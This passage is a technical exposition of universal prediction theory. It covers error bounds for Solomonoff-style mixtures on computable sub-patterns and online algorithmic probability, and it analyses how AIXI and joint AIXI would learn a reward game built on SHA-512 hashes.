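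Dominance holds on every sequence, but it limits only the total log loss. Under one hypothesis, each odd bit is a fair coin flip and the next bit copies it. This hypothesis gives every string of $n$ repeated pairs the probability $2^{-n}$, so the mixture's log loss on these pairs is at most $n$ bits plus a constant. Suppose the odd bits have some regularity and the mixture loses only half a bit on each of them. That leaves another half bit per pair, so the mixture could assign a probability of only 0.71 to the actual value of every even bit forever without exceeding the limit.

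A more useful hypothesis for this comparison would predict the odd bits as $\overline M$ does and predict with certainty that each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. If the mixture contained this hypothesis, $\overline M$'s total loss on the even bits would stay below a constant. However, its probabilities are products of ratios of values of $M$, and estimates of these ratios can fall even when the estimates of $M$ only rise. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's results on error rates, described below, imply that the mixture does not contain this hypothesis.

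### Why the normalised mixture learns the rule

In Lattimore and colleagues' theorem, the rule is a program $f$ that takes any finite string and outputs either a prediction of the next bit or no prediction. If each bit of a sequence appears twice in a row, for example, $f$ can predict a repeat of the last bit when the string has odd length, and make no prediction otherwise. The theorem states that if $f$ predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence $\omega$ and is always correct, then $\overline M(\omega_n\mid\omega_{<n})$ tends to 1 over the positions $n$ where $f$ makes a prediction. The other bits can be arbitrary, and the theorem doesn't cover how well $\overline M$ predicts them.

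The proof compares $M$ with a second distribution, $m$. The value $m(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints exactly $x$ and halts, whereas for $M(x)$ the output only has to begin with $x$. The value $m(x)$ equals $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor. It can be far smaller than $M(x)$ because a program that halts needs extra bits to specify where to stop. For example, if $x$ is a string of $n$ zeros, $M(x)$ stays above a positive constant as $n$ grows, since one short program prints zeros forever. But $m(x)$ tends to zero, because the program must also encode $n$.

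Let $y$ be the string $\omega_{<n}$ followed by the wrong bit, at a position where $f$ names the right one. $M(y)$ counts all programs whose output begins with $y$. Since $f$ is computable, a machine can run any of these programs, compare its output with the bits that $f$ names, and halt at the first disagreement. That disagreement is the last bit of $y$, so every program counted in $M(y)$ becomes a program that prints exactly $y$ and halts, with no extra bits to specify where. $M(y)$ is therefore at most a constant times $m(y)$. Flipping the last bit of the output changes $m$ by at most another constant factor, so

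$$\overline M(\text{wrong bit}\mid\omega_{<n})\;\le\;\frac{M(y)}{M(\omega_{1:n})}\;\le\;C\,\frac{m(\omega_{1:n})}{M(\omega_{1:n})}.$$

The remaining step is to show that $m/M$ tends to zero along every infinite sequence. Lattimore and colleagues relied on a lemma that Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had proved in 2010 but not published. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, report the same result from a copy of the unpublished note that Miller gave them. They add that the ratio does not shrink on strings of zeros followed by a single 1, such as 0001 and 00001. This is consistent with the lemma because these strings are not beginnings of one infinite sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of the lemma's proof, but their own results, described below, mean that the theorem does not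 depend on it.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a version in which $f$ only has to return an answer on prefixes of $\omega$ itself. For example, $\omega$ could list programs that all produce output, each followed by the first bit of its output. To predict that bit, $f$ runs the program, but on a different sequence the program might never finish. They suspect that the theorem fails if $f$ may run forever on $\omega$ instead of abstaining. Such an $f$ can predict the 1s in the sequence that records which programs halt, by running each program until it halts, but it never returns an answer for the 0s.

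### Why the unnormalised mixture can fail

$M$ gives some probability to the sequence ending after the bits seen so far. Lattimore and colleagues use this to build a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, yet the probabilities $M$ gives to the even bits do not converge to 1.

The construction starts with a finite string $z$ after which $M$ gives almost all its probability to the sequence ending. To build $z$ for a fixed number $n$, a program starts with the empty string and approximates $M$ from below. Whenever its estimates show that one continuation of $z$ has a probability above $2^{-n}$, it appends the other bit. Each step excludes more than $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps. After the last step, $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$ are each at most $2^{-n}$.

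However, $M(z)$ itself is much larger. Given only $n$, the procedure prints $z$ and then searches forever without printing anything more. $M(z)$ is therefore at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, and the probability that any bit follows $z$ is at most a constant times $2^{1-n+K(n)}$. For $n=100$, $K(n)$ is about 13 bits plus a constant, so this probability is at most $2^{-86}$, up to a constant factor.

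Joining such strings end to end, each with $n$ large enough to outweigh the complexity of everything before it, gives an infinite sequence. $M$ repeatedly assigns nearly all its probability to the sequence ending, even though the sequence is infinite. Lattimore and colleagues then write every bit twice. A short addition turns any program that stops printing after the $n$-th original bit into one that stops between the two copies of that bit. At infinitely many even positions, $M$ therefore assigns a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending, so its probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed margin.

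$M$ assigns nearly all of the missing probability to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong bit. Its probability for the correct even bit also stays above a positive constant, so a predictor that picks the bit with the higher probability under $M$ makes only finitely many errors on the even bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the construction uses the $M$ that comes from feeding coin flips to a universal machine. They think it also works for some other universal semimeasures, but not for all.

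### How fast the errors shrink

The error at a position is the probability that $\overline M$ assigns to the wrong bit. If a $k$-bit program prints the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant, or about 208 plus a constant for $k=300$. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error on a sub-pattern has a similar limit, proportional to the complexity of the rule $f$.

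Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that they do not. There is a computable rule, and there are arbitrarily long strings that follow it, for which the errors at the positions fixed by the rule add up to at least

$$c\,\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2},$$

where $N$ is the length of the string and $c>0$ is a constant. The rule can be as simple as "every even bit is 0", and repeated bits also work. The growth is extremely slow. Using logarithms to base 2, the fraction is about 1.8 for a string of $2^{64}$ bits and about 10 for a string of $2^{1024}$ bits.

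The squares of the errors do have a finite sum, as do all powers $\gamma$ above 1. If a program of $k$ bits decides whether a string follows the rule, then on every sequence that follows it

$$\sum_{n}(\text{error}_n)^{\gamma}\le O\big(k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}\big),\qquad \sum_{n\le N}\text{error}_n\le O\big(k^{2}\,2^{k}\log^2 N\,(\log\log N)^2\big),$$

where both sums include only positions at which the rule fixes the bit. A sum of squares can be finite only if the errors tend to zero. For rules that always return an answer, the first bound therefore proves Lattimore and colleagues' convergence theorem without the unpublished lemma.

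These bounds are finite but enormous. For a rule of 300 bits, the bound on the sum of squares contains the factor $2^{600}$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether this exponential dependence on $k$ is necessary or a polynomial bound holds for all computable patterns.

### The two-player game

Both the upper and the lower bounds come from a game that Andreev and Kumok introduced. Two players, Alice and Bob, write numbers on the tree of all finite binary strings, where each string $x$ branches into $x0$ and $x1$. Alice gives each string a weight $w(x)$, and her weights add up to at most 1. Bob controls a flow $B(x)$ that is at most 1 at the root and satisfies $B(x0) + B(x1) \le B(x)$. Both may raise their numbers at any time but never lower them. Alice wins if, on some infinite branch, the sum of the ratios $w(x)/B(x)$, or of their $\gamma$-th powers, exceeds a given limit.

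Alice's weight on $x$ represents the probability that the sequence follows the rule up to $x$ and then breaks it. Bob's flow represents the probability that the sequence reaches $x$ and follows the rule, so the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's flow corresponds to the error at that position. Neither player can lower a number because programs can approximate $M$ only from below.

Bob can limit how many large ratios occur on any one branch. Fix a whole number $C$. Whenever $C$ strings on the same branch all have ratios above $1/C$, Bob sends just enough extra flow through all of them to bring one of the ratios down to $1/C$. If this takes an amount $\delta$, the excess $w(x)-B(x)/C$ falls by $\delta/C$ at each of the $C$ strings, and by $\delta$ in total. Alice's weights can create a total excess of at most 1, so Bob never needs more than the total flow of 1 that he has.

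At most $C-1$ ratios on any branch can therefore stay above $1/C$. If Bob could achieve this for every $C$ at once, the second-largest ratio would be at most 1/2, the third-largest at most 1/3, and so on. The sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … grows like a logarithm, but the sum of their squares is finite. Bob has to divide his flow among the values of $C$, which makes his ratios larger by logarithmic factors, but the sum of their squares is still finite.

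Bauwens and Kuznetsov derive a bound on prediction errors from this strategy by letting Alice's moves be the rising estimates of $M$. Bob's replies are computable, so his flow is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of roughly $2^{-k}$, which is the source of the exponential factor. A factor of $2^{-k}$ would add only $k$ bits to a bound on log loss, but the error here is a ratio of probabilities, so the bound on each error grows by a factor of $2^k$.

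Alice has an advantage because she can hold weight in reserve. Suppose she needs a sum above 1 and begins by placing 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. If Bob sends less than 1/2 to 0, both ratios exceed 1/2 and Alice has her sum. If he sends more than 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1, and Alice wins by placing her remaining 1/2 there. If he sends exactly 1/2, he must pass all of it on to 00, since otherwise the ratio at 00 exceeds 1/2. Alice then places her remaining 1/2 on 01. At most 1/2 can ever reach 01, so the ratio there is at least 1, and the ratio at 0 adds at least 1/4.

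Andreev and Kumok's strategy reaches any sum by repeating such threats inside smaller and smaller parts of the tree. Bauwens and Kuznetsov calculated how long the strings must be to reach a given sum, and so obtained the rate $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$.

If Alice had to place all her weights at the start, Bob could divide his flow at each branching in proportion to the weight on each side, and no branch would reach a sum above 1. Andreev and Kumok use the same division to show that the sum of $m/M$ stays bounded on every sequence if the programs behind $M$ can consult an oracle for the halting problem, because the oracle lets Bob know Alice's final weights in advance. The slow divergence of the errors therefore comes from approximating $M$ from below.

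### Classifiers with a time limit

For classification, Bauwens and Kuznetsov found a much better bound. Let a program of $k$ bits compute the correct label $f(x)$ for every input $x$, within a running time that some fixed computable function limits. Then for any inputs $x_1,x_2,\dots$ and any $\gamma>1$, the $\gamma$-th powers of $\overline M$'s errors on the labels add up to at most

$$O\big(k^{1+\gamma}\log^{2\gamma}k\big).$$

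For squares, this is $k^3\log^4 k$ times a constant. The time limit can be as generous as we like and affects only the constant.

The improvement comes from treating all of the roughly $2^k$ classifiers of up to $k$ bits together. A strategy for Bob that covers them all needs to encode only $k$, not a particular classifier, and this takes about $2\log k$ bits. The time limit makes this possible because a program can list all the classifiers and substitute a fixed answer whenever one takes too long.

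Playing a separate game for each classifier would bring back the factor of $2^k$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov avoid this with an idea from the halving algorithm, a classic learning method. At each label, they follow the majority of the remaining classifiers. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of those classifiers drop out, so this can happen only about $k$ times, and Bob needs only about $k$ games. The argument requires all the rules to make predictions at the same positions, which classifiers do but computable patterns in general need not. It also works for labels of any fixed length, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know how to prove it for labels of arbitrary length.

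Even for classifiers, the errors themselves can add up without limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show this for the classifier that gives every input the label 0. For suitable inputs, the sum of $\overline M$'s errors on these labels grows at least as fast as $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$, where $N$ is the number of inputs.

### Online algorithmic probability

A classifier predicts labels and does not need to predict its inputs. *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, a 2008 paper by Chernov, Shen and colleagues, develops a theory for such cases. In one example, a referee tosses a coin before each game of a tournament to decide who starts. We can give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss without assigning probabilities to the results of the games.

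An online semimeasure $P$ assigns probabilities only to the bits $b_i$ and treats the strings $x_i$ before them as given. Adding an input leaves the probability unchanged, and adding a bit divides it:

$$P(x_1,b_1,\dots,b_{n-1},x_n)=P(x_1,b_1,\dots,b_{n-1}),$$
$$P(x_1,b_1,\dots,x_n,0)+P(x_1,b_1,\dots,x_n,1)\le P(x_1,b_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Chernov and colleagues prove that one of the online semimeasures that programs can approximate from below dominates all the others. This is online algorithmic probability, $M_{\rm on}$. One way to construct it is to choose a machine at random, with a positive probability for each, and let that machine read the inputs one at a time and produce a bit after each.

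Bauwens and Kuznetsov derive a bound for $M_{\rm on}$ in a few lines. Let $h_n$ be the list of the first $n-1$ inputs with their correct labels, and let $p_n$ be the probability that $M_{\rm on}$ gives to the $n$-th correct label. Since $1-p\le\ln(1/p)$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, the sum of the errors is at most the total log loss in natural units:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(1-p_n)\;\le\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac{1}{p_n}\;=\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac{M_{\rm on}(h_n,x_n)}{M_{\rm on}(h_{n+1})}.$$

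Because inputs cost nothing, $M_{\rm on}(h_n,x_n)=M_{\rm on}(h_n)$. Each denominator therefore cancels against the next numerator, and the sum is at most $\ln\big(1/M_{\rm on}(h_{N+1})\big)$. One of the hypotheses in $M_{\rm on}$ runs the $k$-bit program for $f$ on every input and gives each correct label a probability of 1. By dominance, $M_{\rm on}(h_{N+1})\ge c\,2^{-k}$ for every $N$, and so

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n)\;\le\;k\ln 2+O(1).$$

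The bound holds for arbitrary inputs and requires neither a time limit on the classifier nor normalisation. For $M$, the cancellation fails because each input lowers the probability of the history, and its factor remains in the product.

The table compares the bounds for a rule of 100 bits, ignoring constant factors and constant terms.

| Predictor and rule | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors | Squared-error bound for $k=100$ |
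|---|---|---|---|
| $\overline M$, any computable pattern | can grow without limit | at most $k^4\,2^{2k}$ | about $10^{68}$ |
| $\overline M$, classifier with a time limit | can grow without limit | at most $k^3\log^4 k$ | about 2 billion |
| $M_{\rm on}$, any computable classifier | at most $k\ln 2$ | at most $k\ln 2$ | about 69 |

Online algorithmic probability also works for rules that give only probabilities for the labels. By dominance, the total log loss of online algorithmic probability exceeds that of such a rule by at most the rule's complexity plus a constant. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether $\overline M$ learns probabilistic sub-patterns when the surrounding bits are arbitrary.

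Bauwens (2013), in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, proves that an online predictor for the inputs and another for the labels cannot always be combined into one that predicts the whole sequence as well as $M$. He considers the shortest program that computes each odd bit from all the bits before it, and the shortest that does the same for the even bits. On some sequences, their combined length exceeds the complexity of the whole sequence by at least about 0.2 bits per bit. In his construction, the second bit of each pair determines the first, given the earlier pairs, so swapping the bits in each pair removes the excess, up to a logarithmic term.

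### Which bounds apply to AIXI's rewards

Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that AIXI's chronological mixture $\xi$ is a form of online algorithmic probability. It takes only the agent's actions as inputs, so it must predict the observations as well as the rewards, even if the agent's objective depends only on the rewards.

If a program of $k$ bits computes every percept from the actions so far, the online bound applies to the whole percept. The errors on all observation and reward bits then add up to at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant, whatever the agent does.

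Observations may also be random while a rule fixes each reward from the history. If a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the percepts given the actions, the expected extra log loss of $\xi$ over $\mu$, in nats, is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. Every step contributes zero or more to this total. At a reward bit, $\mu$ gives the correct value probability 1, so if $\xi$ gives it probability $p$, the extra loss is $\ln(1/p)$, which is at least the error $1-p$. The expected sum of the errors on the rewards therefore has the same bound, however much noise the observations contain.

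If the observations have no computable source, the only results available are those on sub-patterns. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent's button press matches the first bit of the previous observation, and the observations are otherwise arbitrary. For any fixed computable sequence of actions, $\xi$ becomes a universal semimeasure over percepts, so Lattimore and colleagues' convergence theorem and Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bounds apply to its normalised version. Neither paper proves its results for actions that AIXI chooses itself, which depend on values that no program can compute.

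AIXI's formula also uses $\xi$ without normalising it, and any probability that the percepts will end adds nothing to the expected reward. If this probability were the same after every action, it would reduce all the expected rewards by the same factor and leave AIXI's choice unchanged, but none of these theorems guarantees that it is the same.

An agent could obtain the $k\ln 2$ bound for its rewards alone by using an online mixture that takes observations as additional inputs. This would be enough to choose an action for the next reward if that reward depended only on the action and what the agent had already seen. It would not be enough for AIXI's planning, which needs probabilities for observations because it averages over those that may follow each action. The bound that covers the rewards in the SHA-512 game therefore depends on whether the hashed strings come from a computable source.

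## AIXI and a history of SHA-512 hashes

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a 2014 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a game with hashed observations. In each round, the agent sees a 512-bit string $h$ that looks random and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. Whichever button it presses, it then sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose SHA-512 hash is $h$. Pressing 1 earns a dollar, and pressing 0 earns nothing. A person would soon ignore both strings and press 1 every time.

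The post is mainly about AIXItl, which has a time limit, but it first considers AIXI itself. It offers an intuition, but no proof, that AIXI would press 1 in most rounds. Part of this claim can be proved if $s$ comes from a computable source, the simplest of which is a fair coin that determines every bit of $s$.

In round $i$, the agent sees $h_i$, presses button $b_i$, and receives the reward $r_i=b_i$ and the string $s_i$. Because AIXI's actions and percepts alternate, the percept that follows $b_i$ consists of $r_i$, $s_i$ and $h_{i+1}$. When AIXI chooses $b_i$, it has seen $h_i$ but not $s_i$.

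### The log loss of two hypotheses

One hypothesis in AIXI's mixture $\xi$ has exactly the rules of the game. It produces each $s_i$ with 256 coin flips, computes $h_i$ from $s_i$, and sets the reward equal to the button. The probability it gives to the percepts of $n$ complete rounds is

$$\mu(h_1r_1s_1\dots h_nr_ns_n\,\|\,b_1\dots b_n)=2^{-256n}$$

if they follow the rules, and 0 if they do not. This is the hash hypothesis. The random-strings hypothesis has the same rule for rewards but treats $h$ and $s$ as unrelated coin flips, so it gives the same percepts a probability of only $2^{-768n}$.

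| Log loss per round, in bits | $h$ | Reward | $s$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash hypothesis | 256 | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| Random-strings hypothesis | 512 | 0 | 256 | 768 |

The hash hypothesis saves 512 bits of log loss per round, but its program is longer because it includes SHA-512. Suppose that the program for random strings is 200 bits long and that SHA-512 adds 10,000 bits. The hypothesis with the smaller sum of program length and log loss has the larger share of the mixture. If its sum is $k$ bits smaller, its share is $2^k$ times as large.

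| Rounds completed | Hash hypothesis, program plus log loss | Random-strings hypothesis, program plus log loss | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,760 | 7,880 | random strings, by 4,880 |
| 19 | 15,064 | 14,792 | random strings, by 272 |
| 20 | 15,320 | 15,560 | hash, by 240 |
| 100 | 35,800 | 77,000 | hash, by 41,200 |

The hash hypothesis overtakes the random-strings hypothesis during round 20. When $h_{20}$ appears, the random-strings hypothesis's lead shrinks from 272 bits to 16. AIXI then presses a button, and the first 16 bits of $s_{20}$ remove the rest of the lead. If SHA-512 added 5,000 bits to the program, the hash hypothesis would overtake in round 10, and if it added 50,000 bits, in round 98.

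This change affects only AIXI's predictions of the strings. Under both hypotheses, the reward equals the button pressed, so AIXI has the same reason to press 1 before and after round 20.

### Why the preimage is almost certainly unique

The hash hypothesis has no log loss on $s$ because $h$ almost certainly determines it. There are $2^{256}$ strings of 256 bits and $2^{512}$ possible hashes. If SHA-512 behaves like a function that assigns hashes at random, each string other than $s$ has a chance of $2^{-512}$ of sharing its hash. The expected number of other preimages is therefore

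$$\frac{2^{256}-1}{2^{512}}\approx 2^{-256}\approx 10^{-77}.$$

Nobody has proved that SHA-512 behaves this way, though NIST expects any change to a message to change its hash with very high probability. Under the same assumption, the expected number of pairs of 256-bit strings with equal hashes is about one half, and the chance that no two of these strings have the same hash is about 60%.

The short length of $s$ matters because if $s$ had 1,024 bits, about $2^{512}$ strings would match each $h$, and no amount of computing time would identify the right one. The hash hypothesis would have a log loss of about 512 bits on $h$ and another 512 on $s$. Its total loss per round would still be 512 bits lower than that of the hypothesis that $h$ and $s$ are unrelated random strings, with the whole saving on $s$.

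In the actual game, even the later bits of $h$ are predictable. At first, each bit of $h$ rules out about half of the candidates for $s$, so it adds about one bit of log loss. After 256 bits, about one wrong candidate remains on average. After 276 bits, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is about one in a million. Once the hash hypothesis has nearly all the weight, $\xi$ can therefore predict most of the second half of a hash from the first half.

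If two strings matched $h$, the hash hypothesis would give each a probability of one half. Its log loss would be 255 bits on $h$ and 1 bit on $s$, again 256 in total. The predicted reward would be the same, since it does not depend on $s$.

### How the mixture inverts the hash

The LessWrong post describes the hash hypothesis as a large group of programs, each with a different list of strings $s_1,s_2,\dots$ written into it. Before $h_n$ appears, the group includes programs for all $2^{256}$ possible values of $s_n$, and each value has equal total weight. When $h_n$ appears, the sum that defines $\xi$ drops every program that prints a different hash. The remaining programs almost certainly all contain the same $s_n$, so $\xi$ predicts that string.

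Each of these programs only hashes the string it already contains, so none of them searches for a preimage. Summing over all the programs amounts to trying $2^{256}$ strings, and a mathematical definition can include such a sum without anyone having to compute it.

Hutter reached a similar conclusion about encryption by considering the inverse function instead. In RSA, the public key is a product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt messages quickly. A short program can find the primes by trying all factors and then decrypt the message, so AIXI needs very little information to learn how to decrypt. The program would be extremely slow, but that does not reduce its weight. Hutter regards this separation of data requirements from computing time as one of the main ideas of his theory.

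Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute for a noticeable share of strings. That version counts only programs that finish within a set number of steps, whereas $\xi$ has no such limit.

### What follows from Solomonoff's theorem

Comparing two hypotheses is not a proof, because $\xi$ contains infinitely many others. When $s$ is uniformly random, however, the hash hypothesis is the true source $\mu$ and is computable, so Solomonoff's theorem applies. In the example, $K(\mu)$ is about 10,200 bits.

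The expected log loss of $\xi$ over $n$ rounds lies between $256n$ and about $256n+10{,}200$ bits. The earlier bound for rewards that follow a rule among random observations also applies. Let $p_i$ be the probability that $\xi$ gives to the actual reward in round $i$, given the button AIXI pressed. Then, ignoring constants,

$$\mathbf E_\mu\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-p_i)\Big]\;\le\;10{,}200\,\ln 2\;\approx\;7{,}070.$$

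This holds no matter how AIXI chooses its buttons. With probability 1, the sum is finite and $p_i$ tends to 1. The probability that $\xi$ assigns to the correct $s_i$ after seeing $h_i$ also approaches its probability under $\mu$, which is 1 whenever the preimage is unique.

The comparison above suggests that $\xi$ learns the hash rule in about 20 rounds, but the theorem allows errors on rewards even after a million rounds, as long as their expected total stays below the limit.

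### The same game with random strings

Suppose $h$ and $s$ are unrelated random strings, and pressing 1 still earns a dollar. The random-strings hypothesis is now the true source. Its program is only 200 bits long, so the bound on the expected errors on rewards falls from about 7,070 to about 139.

The guarantee is therefore stronger for random strings than for hashes, even though $\xi$ incurs 512 more bits of log loss per round on random strings. This is because the limit for hashes includes the complexity of SHA-512, which has no effect on the reward. During the first 19 rounds, the random-strings hypothesis predicts the rewards perfectly in both games, so the weaker guarantee does not imply that AIXI needs fifty times as long to learn which button gives the reward when the strings are hashes.

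A commenter on the LessWrong post made the same comparison and expected AIXItl to fail on hashes only if it would also fail on random noise, because the relation between $h$ and $s$ doesn't affect how the reward depends on the button. For AIXI, which has no time limit, the best action and the kind of guarantee are the same in both games.

AIXI could still tell the two games apart before pressing a button. At most one in $2^{256}$ random 512-bit strings has a 256-bit preimage, so if the first 100 rounds used real hashes and round 101 used a random string, the hash hypothesis would almost certainly give that string a probability of zero and drop out of the mixture. A hypothesis that the hashes stop after 100 rounds would take its place, because encoding the number 100 adds only about 15 bits, while the random-strings hypothesis is about 41,000 bits behind.

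AIXI could not tell from the past rounds whether the reward rule had changed too. A program in which pressing 1 is still rewarded and a program in which pressing 0 is now rewarded would fit the first 100 rounds equally well. AIXI would favour the shorter program, probably the one in which the rule stays the same. In the original game, every $h$ has a preimage, so this never happens.

### Predictions for the other button

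AIXI's choice also depends on its predictions for the button it does not press, and Solomonoff's theorem does not cover those predictions. Hutter notes that AIXI's choices would converge to the best ones, at least for a limited horizon, if its prediction errors for the other actions were always at most a constant factor larger than its errors for the action it takes. But he adds that some relevant environments do not meet this condition.

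Suppose AIXI presses button 1 in each of the first thousand rounds. Under one hypothesis, the reward in dollars equals the button number, and under another, every press earns a dollar. Both predict the same percepts in these rounds, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The second may have the shorter program, and then $\xi$ will keep predicting that button 0 also earns a dollar. This mistake is harmless here because both hypotheses predict a full dollar for button 1.

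An AIXI that looks only at the reward for the current round will in fact press 0 only finitely many times. The argument requires uniformly random $s$ and rewards of 0 or 1. It starts with the share of the true hypothesis $\mu$ in the mixture, which is

$$\frac{w\,\mu(\text{percepts so far}\,\|\,\text{presses})}{\xi(\text{percepts so far}\,\|\,\text{presses})},\qquad w\approx 2^{-10{,}200}.$$

When $\mu$ generates the percepts, the ratio $\xi/\mu$ has an expected value of at most 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. So with probability at least 99%, $\mu$'s share always stays above $w/100$. Since $\mu$ predicts a reward of 1 for button 1, that button's expected reward under $\xi$ also stays above $w/100$.

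AIXI presses 0 only if it expects at least as much reward from that button. The reward is then 0, so $\xi$ has made an error of at least $w/100$. The errors have a finite sum, so AIXI can make only finitely many such presses. Replacing 100 with larger numbers brings the probability as close to 1 as we like. However, the limit on the number of wrong presses is larger than $2^{10{,}200}$, so we can't use it to predict how AIXI does in any realistic number of rounds.

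Even if AIXI plans further ahead, it will not press 0 forever. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. An AIXI that always pressed 0 would therefore come to expect almost no future reward. But the share of $\mu$ stays above a fixed positive number, so AIXI would then expect more reward from switching to 1.

This kind of convergence holds only for the policy the agent is following, so, as *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out, the agent may never learn to predict the value of the best policy. In the SHA-512 game, this can happen to an AIXI that presses 1 often enough to earn some reward but less often than it should.

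*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows how a universal mixture can make AIXI imitate any chosen computable policy. For every environment, the mixture also includes a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The copies receive nearly all the weight. As long as AIXI follows the policy, the originals and the copies predict the same percepts, so the originals never regain weight. AIXI deviates only if it expects almost no reward from continuing.

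Suppose the chosen policy presses 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. This policy earns about half of the available money, which is enough to keep AIXI from deviating. If AIXI discounts later rewards, we can bring its total value as close as we like to that of the policy. AIXI's predictions for the buttons it presses still converge, by Solomonoff's theorem, but it continues to expect that pressing 1 in an even round would end all rewards.

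This mixture is universal and also learns the hash rule, although it is contrived and the LessWrong post is presumably about a more natural one. A proof that an AIXI that plans ahead presses 1 in most rounds therefore needs some assumption about the universal machine that determines the weights.

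## How complexity penalties and exploration affect the agent's choices

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a 2014 post about the SHA-512 game, predicts that AIXI will press 1 in most rounds but not all. It gives two reasons for the exceptions. AIXI may press 0 to explore, and its prior contains an "incentive to minimize K" of the sequence of button presses. AIXI as Hutter defined it has no such incentive, and whether it presses 0 to explore depends on details of the prior.

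### Presses cost nothing in the chronological mixture

AIXI's mixture $\xi$ takes the button presses as inputs, so they incur no complexity penalty. Each reward equals the button pressed, so the rewards are as irregular as the presses, but predicting the rewards requires no bits once the presses are given.

The post's claim makes sense for the models it describes. Each model contains a list of strings $s_i$ and a list of bits $b_i$, and prints the whole history, including the presses. Such a program must be longer if the presses are irregular, but it belongs in a joint mixture, not in $\xi$.

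Even a complexity penalty on button presses would not favour one button over the other. Any program that prints a million ones becomes a program that prints a million zeros if we flip its output, so the two sequences have the same complexity up to a small constant. The penalty would instead be larger for irregular sequences. It would be about a million bits for a million presses chosen by coin toss, and about 127 bits for seven zeros at random positions among a million ones.

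### The joint mixture

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study an agent that does use a joint mixture, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal mixture $M$ to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. To compare actions after a history $h$, it needs the probability of each percept $e$ given an action $a$:

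$$M(e\mid ha)=\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}.$$

An improbable press shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The agent therefore loses no expected reward merely because its press was hard to predict.

The press still changes the weights of the hypotheses. After the press, hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $w_\nu\,\nu(ha)/M(ha)$, which is larger if $\nu$ predicted the press. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world.

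They also describe a case in which the effect disappears. Suppose every hypothesis pairs a policy $\pi$ that produces the presses with an environment $\nu$ that produces the percepts, and has weight $2^{-K(\pi)}2^{-K(\nu)}$. The sum over pairs then splits into a factor for the presses and a factor for the percepts. The factor for the presses cancels, and the factor for the percepts is the chronological mixture up to a constant factor. A complexity cost on presses can therefore affect the agent's choices only through hypotheses that link the presses to the percepts in some further way.

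For example, suppose the agent mixed both buttons for a thousand rounds, learned that the reward equals the button, and has pressed 1 ever since. If it now considers pressing 0 in round $n$, much of the probability that $M$ gives to this press comes from programs that contain the number $n$. Such a program can use the same number to change the reward rule in round $n$, which adds only a few bits. In the chronological mixture, a program that changes the reward rule in round $n$ needs enough bits for the whole description of $n$. Joint AIXI therefore gives more weight than the chronological mixture to the possibility that the rule changes exactly when the agent breaks its habit.

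Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a game in which the reward equals the button and there are no observations. This is the SHA-512 game without the strings. They take a sequence in which every bit appears twice, which Lattimore and colleagues built to defeat the unnormalised mixture, and treat the first copy of each bit as the press and the second as the reward. On this sequence, the joint mixture's log loss on the rewards grows without limit, while the chronological mixture's stays below a constant. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate the chronological one, and Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the chronological mixture doesn't dominate the joint one either.

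The presses in this proof are uncomputable and chosen to cause the failure. Joint AIXI might never make them, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments. They also prove that normalising the joint mixture fixes the failure in deterministic environments. The probability of the correct percept then tends to 1 for any sequence of presses, as long as the percepts never end.

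The SHA-512 game is not deterministic, since the strings are random, but the theorem on selected bits that underlies this result still applies directly to its rewards, because a program can compute each reward from the press before it. The theorem also applies to $s$ when the preimage is unique, because a program can find $s$ by trying all $2^{256}$ strings.

Another repair changes the order of the steps by first turning each joint hypothesis into an environment that takes actions as inputs, then averaging these environments with weights that only percepts can change. The resulting mixture dominates both the chronological mixture and the one that joint AIXI uses.

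AIXI chooses its actions through a calculation harder than any in its own hypotheses, so no hypothesis is sure to predict them. One solution gives the hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that may also consult the oracle. An agent that uses the oracle can then be one of its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions together with their percepts.

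### What it costs to single out a round

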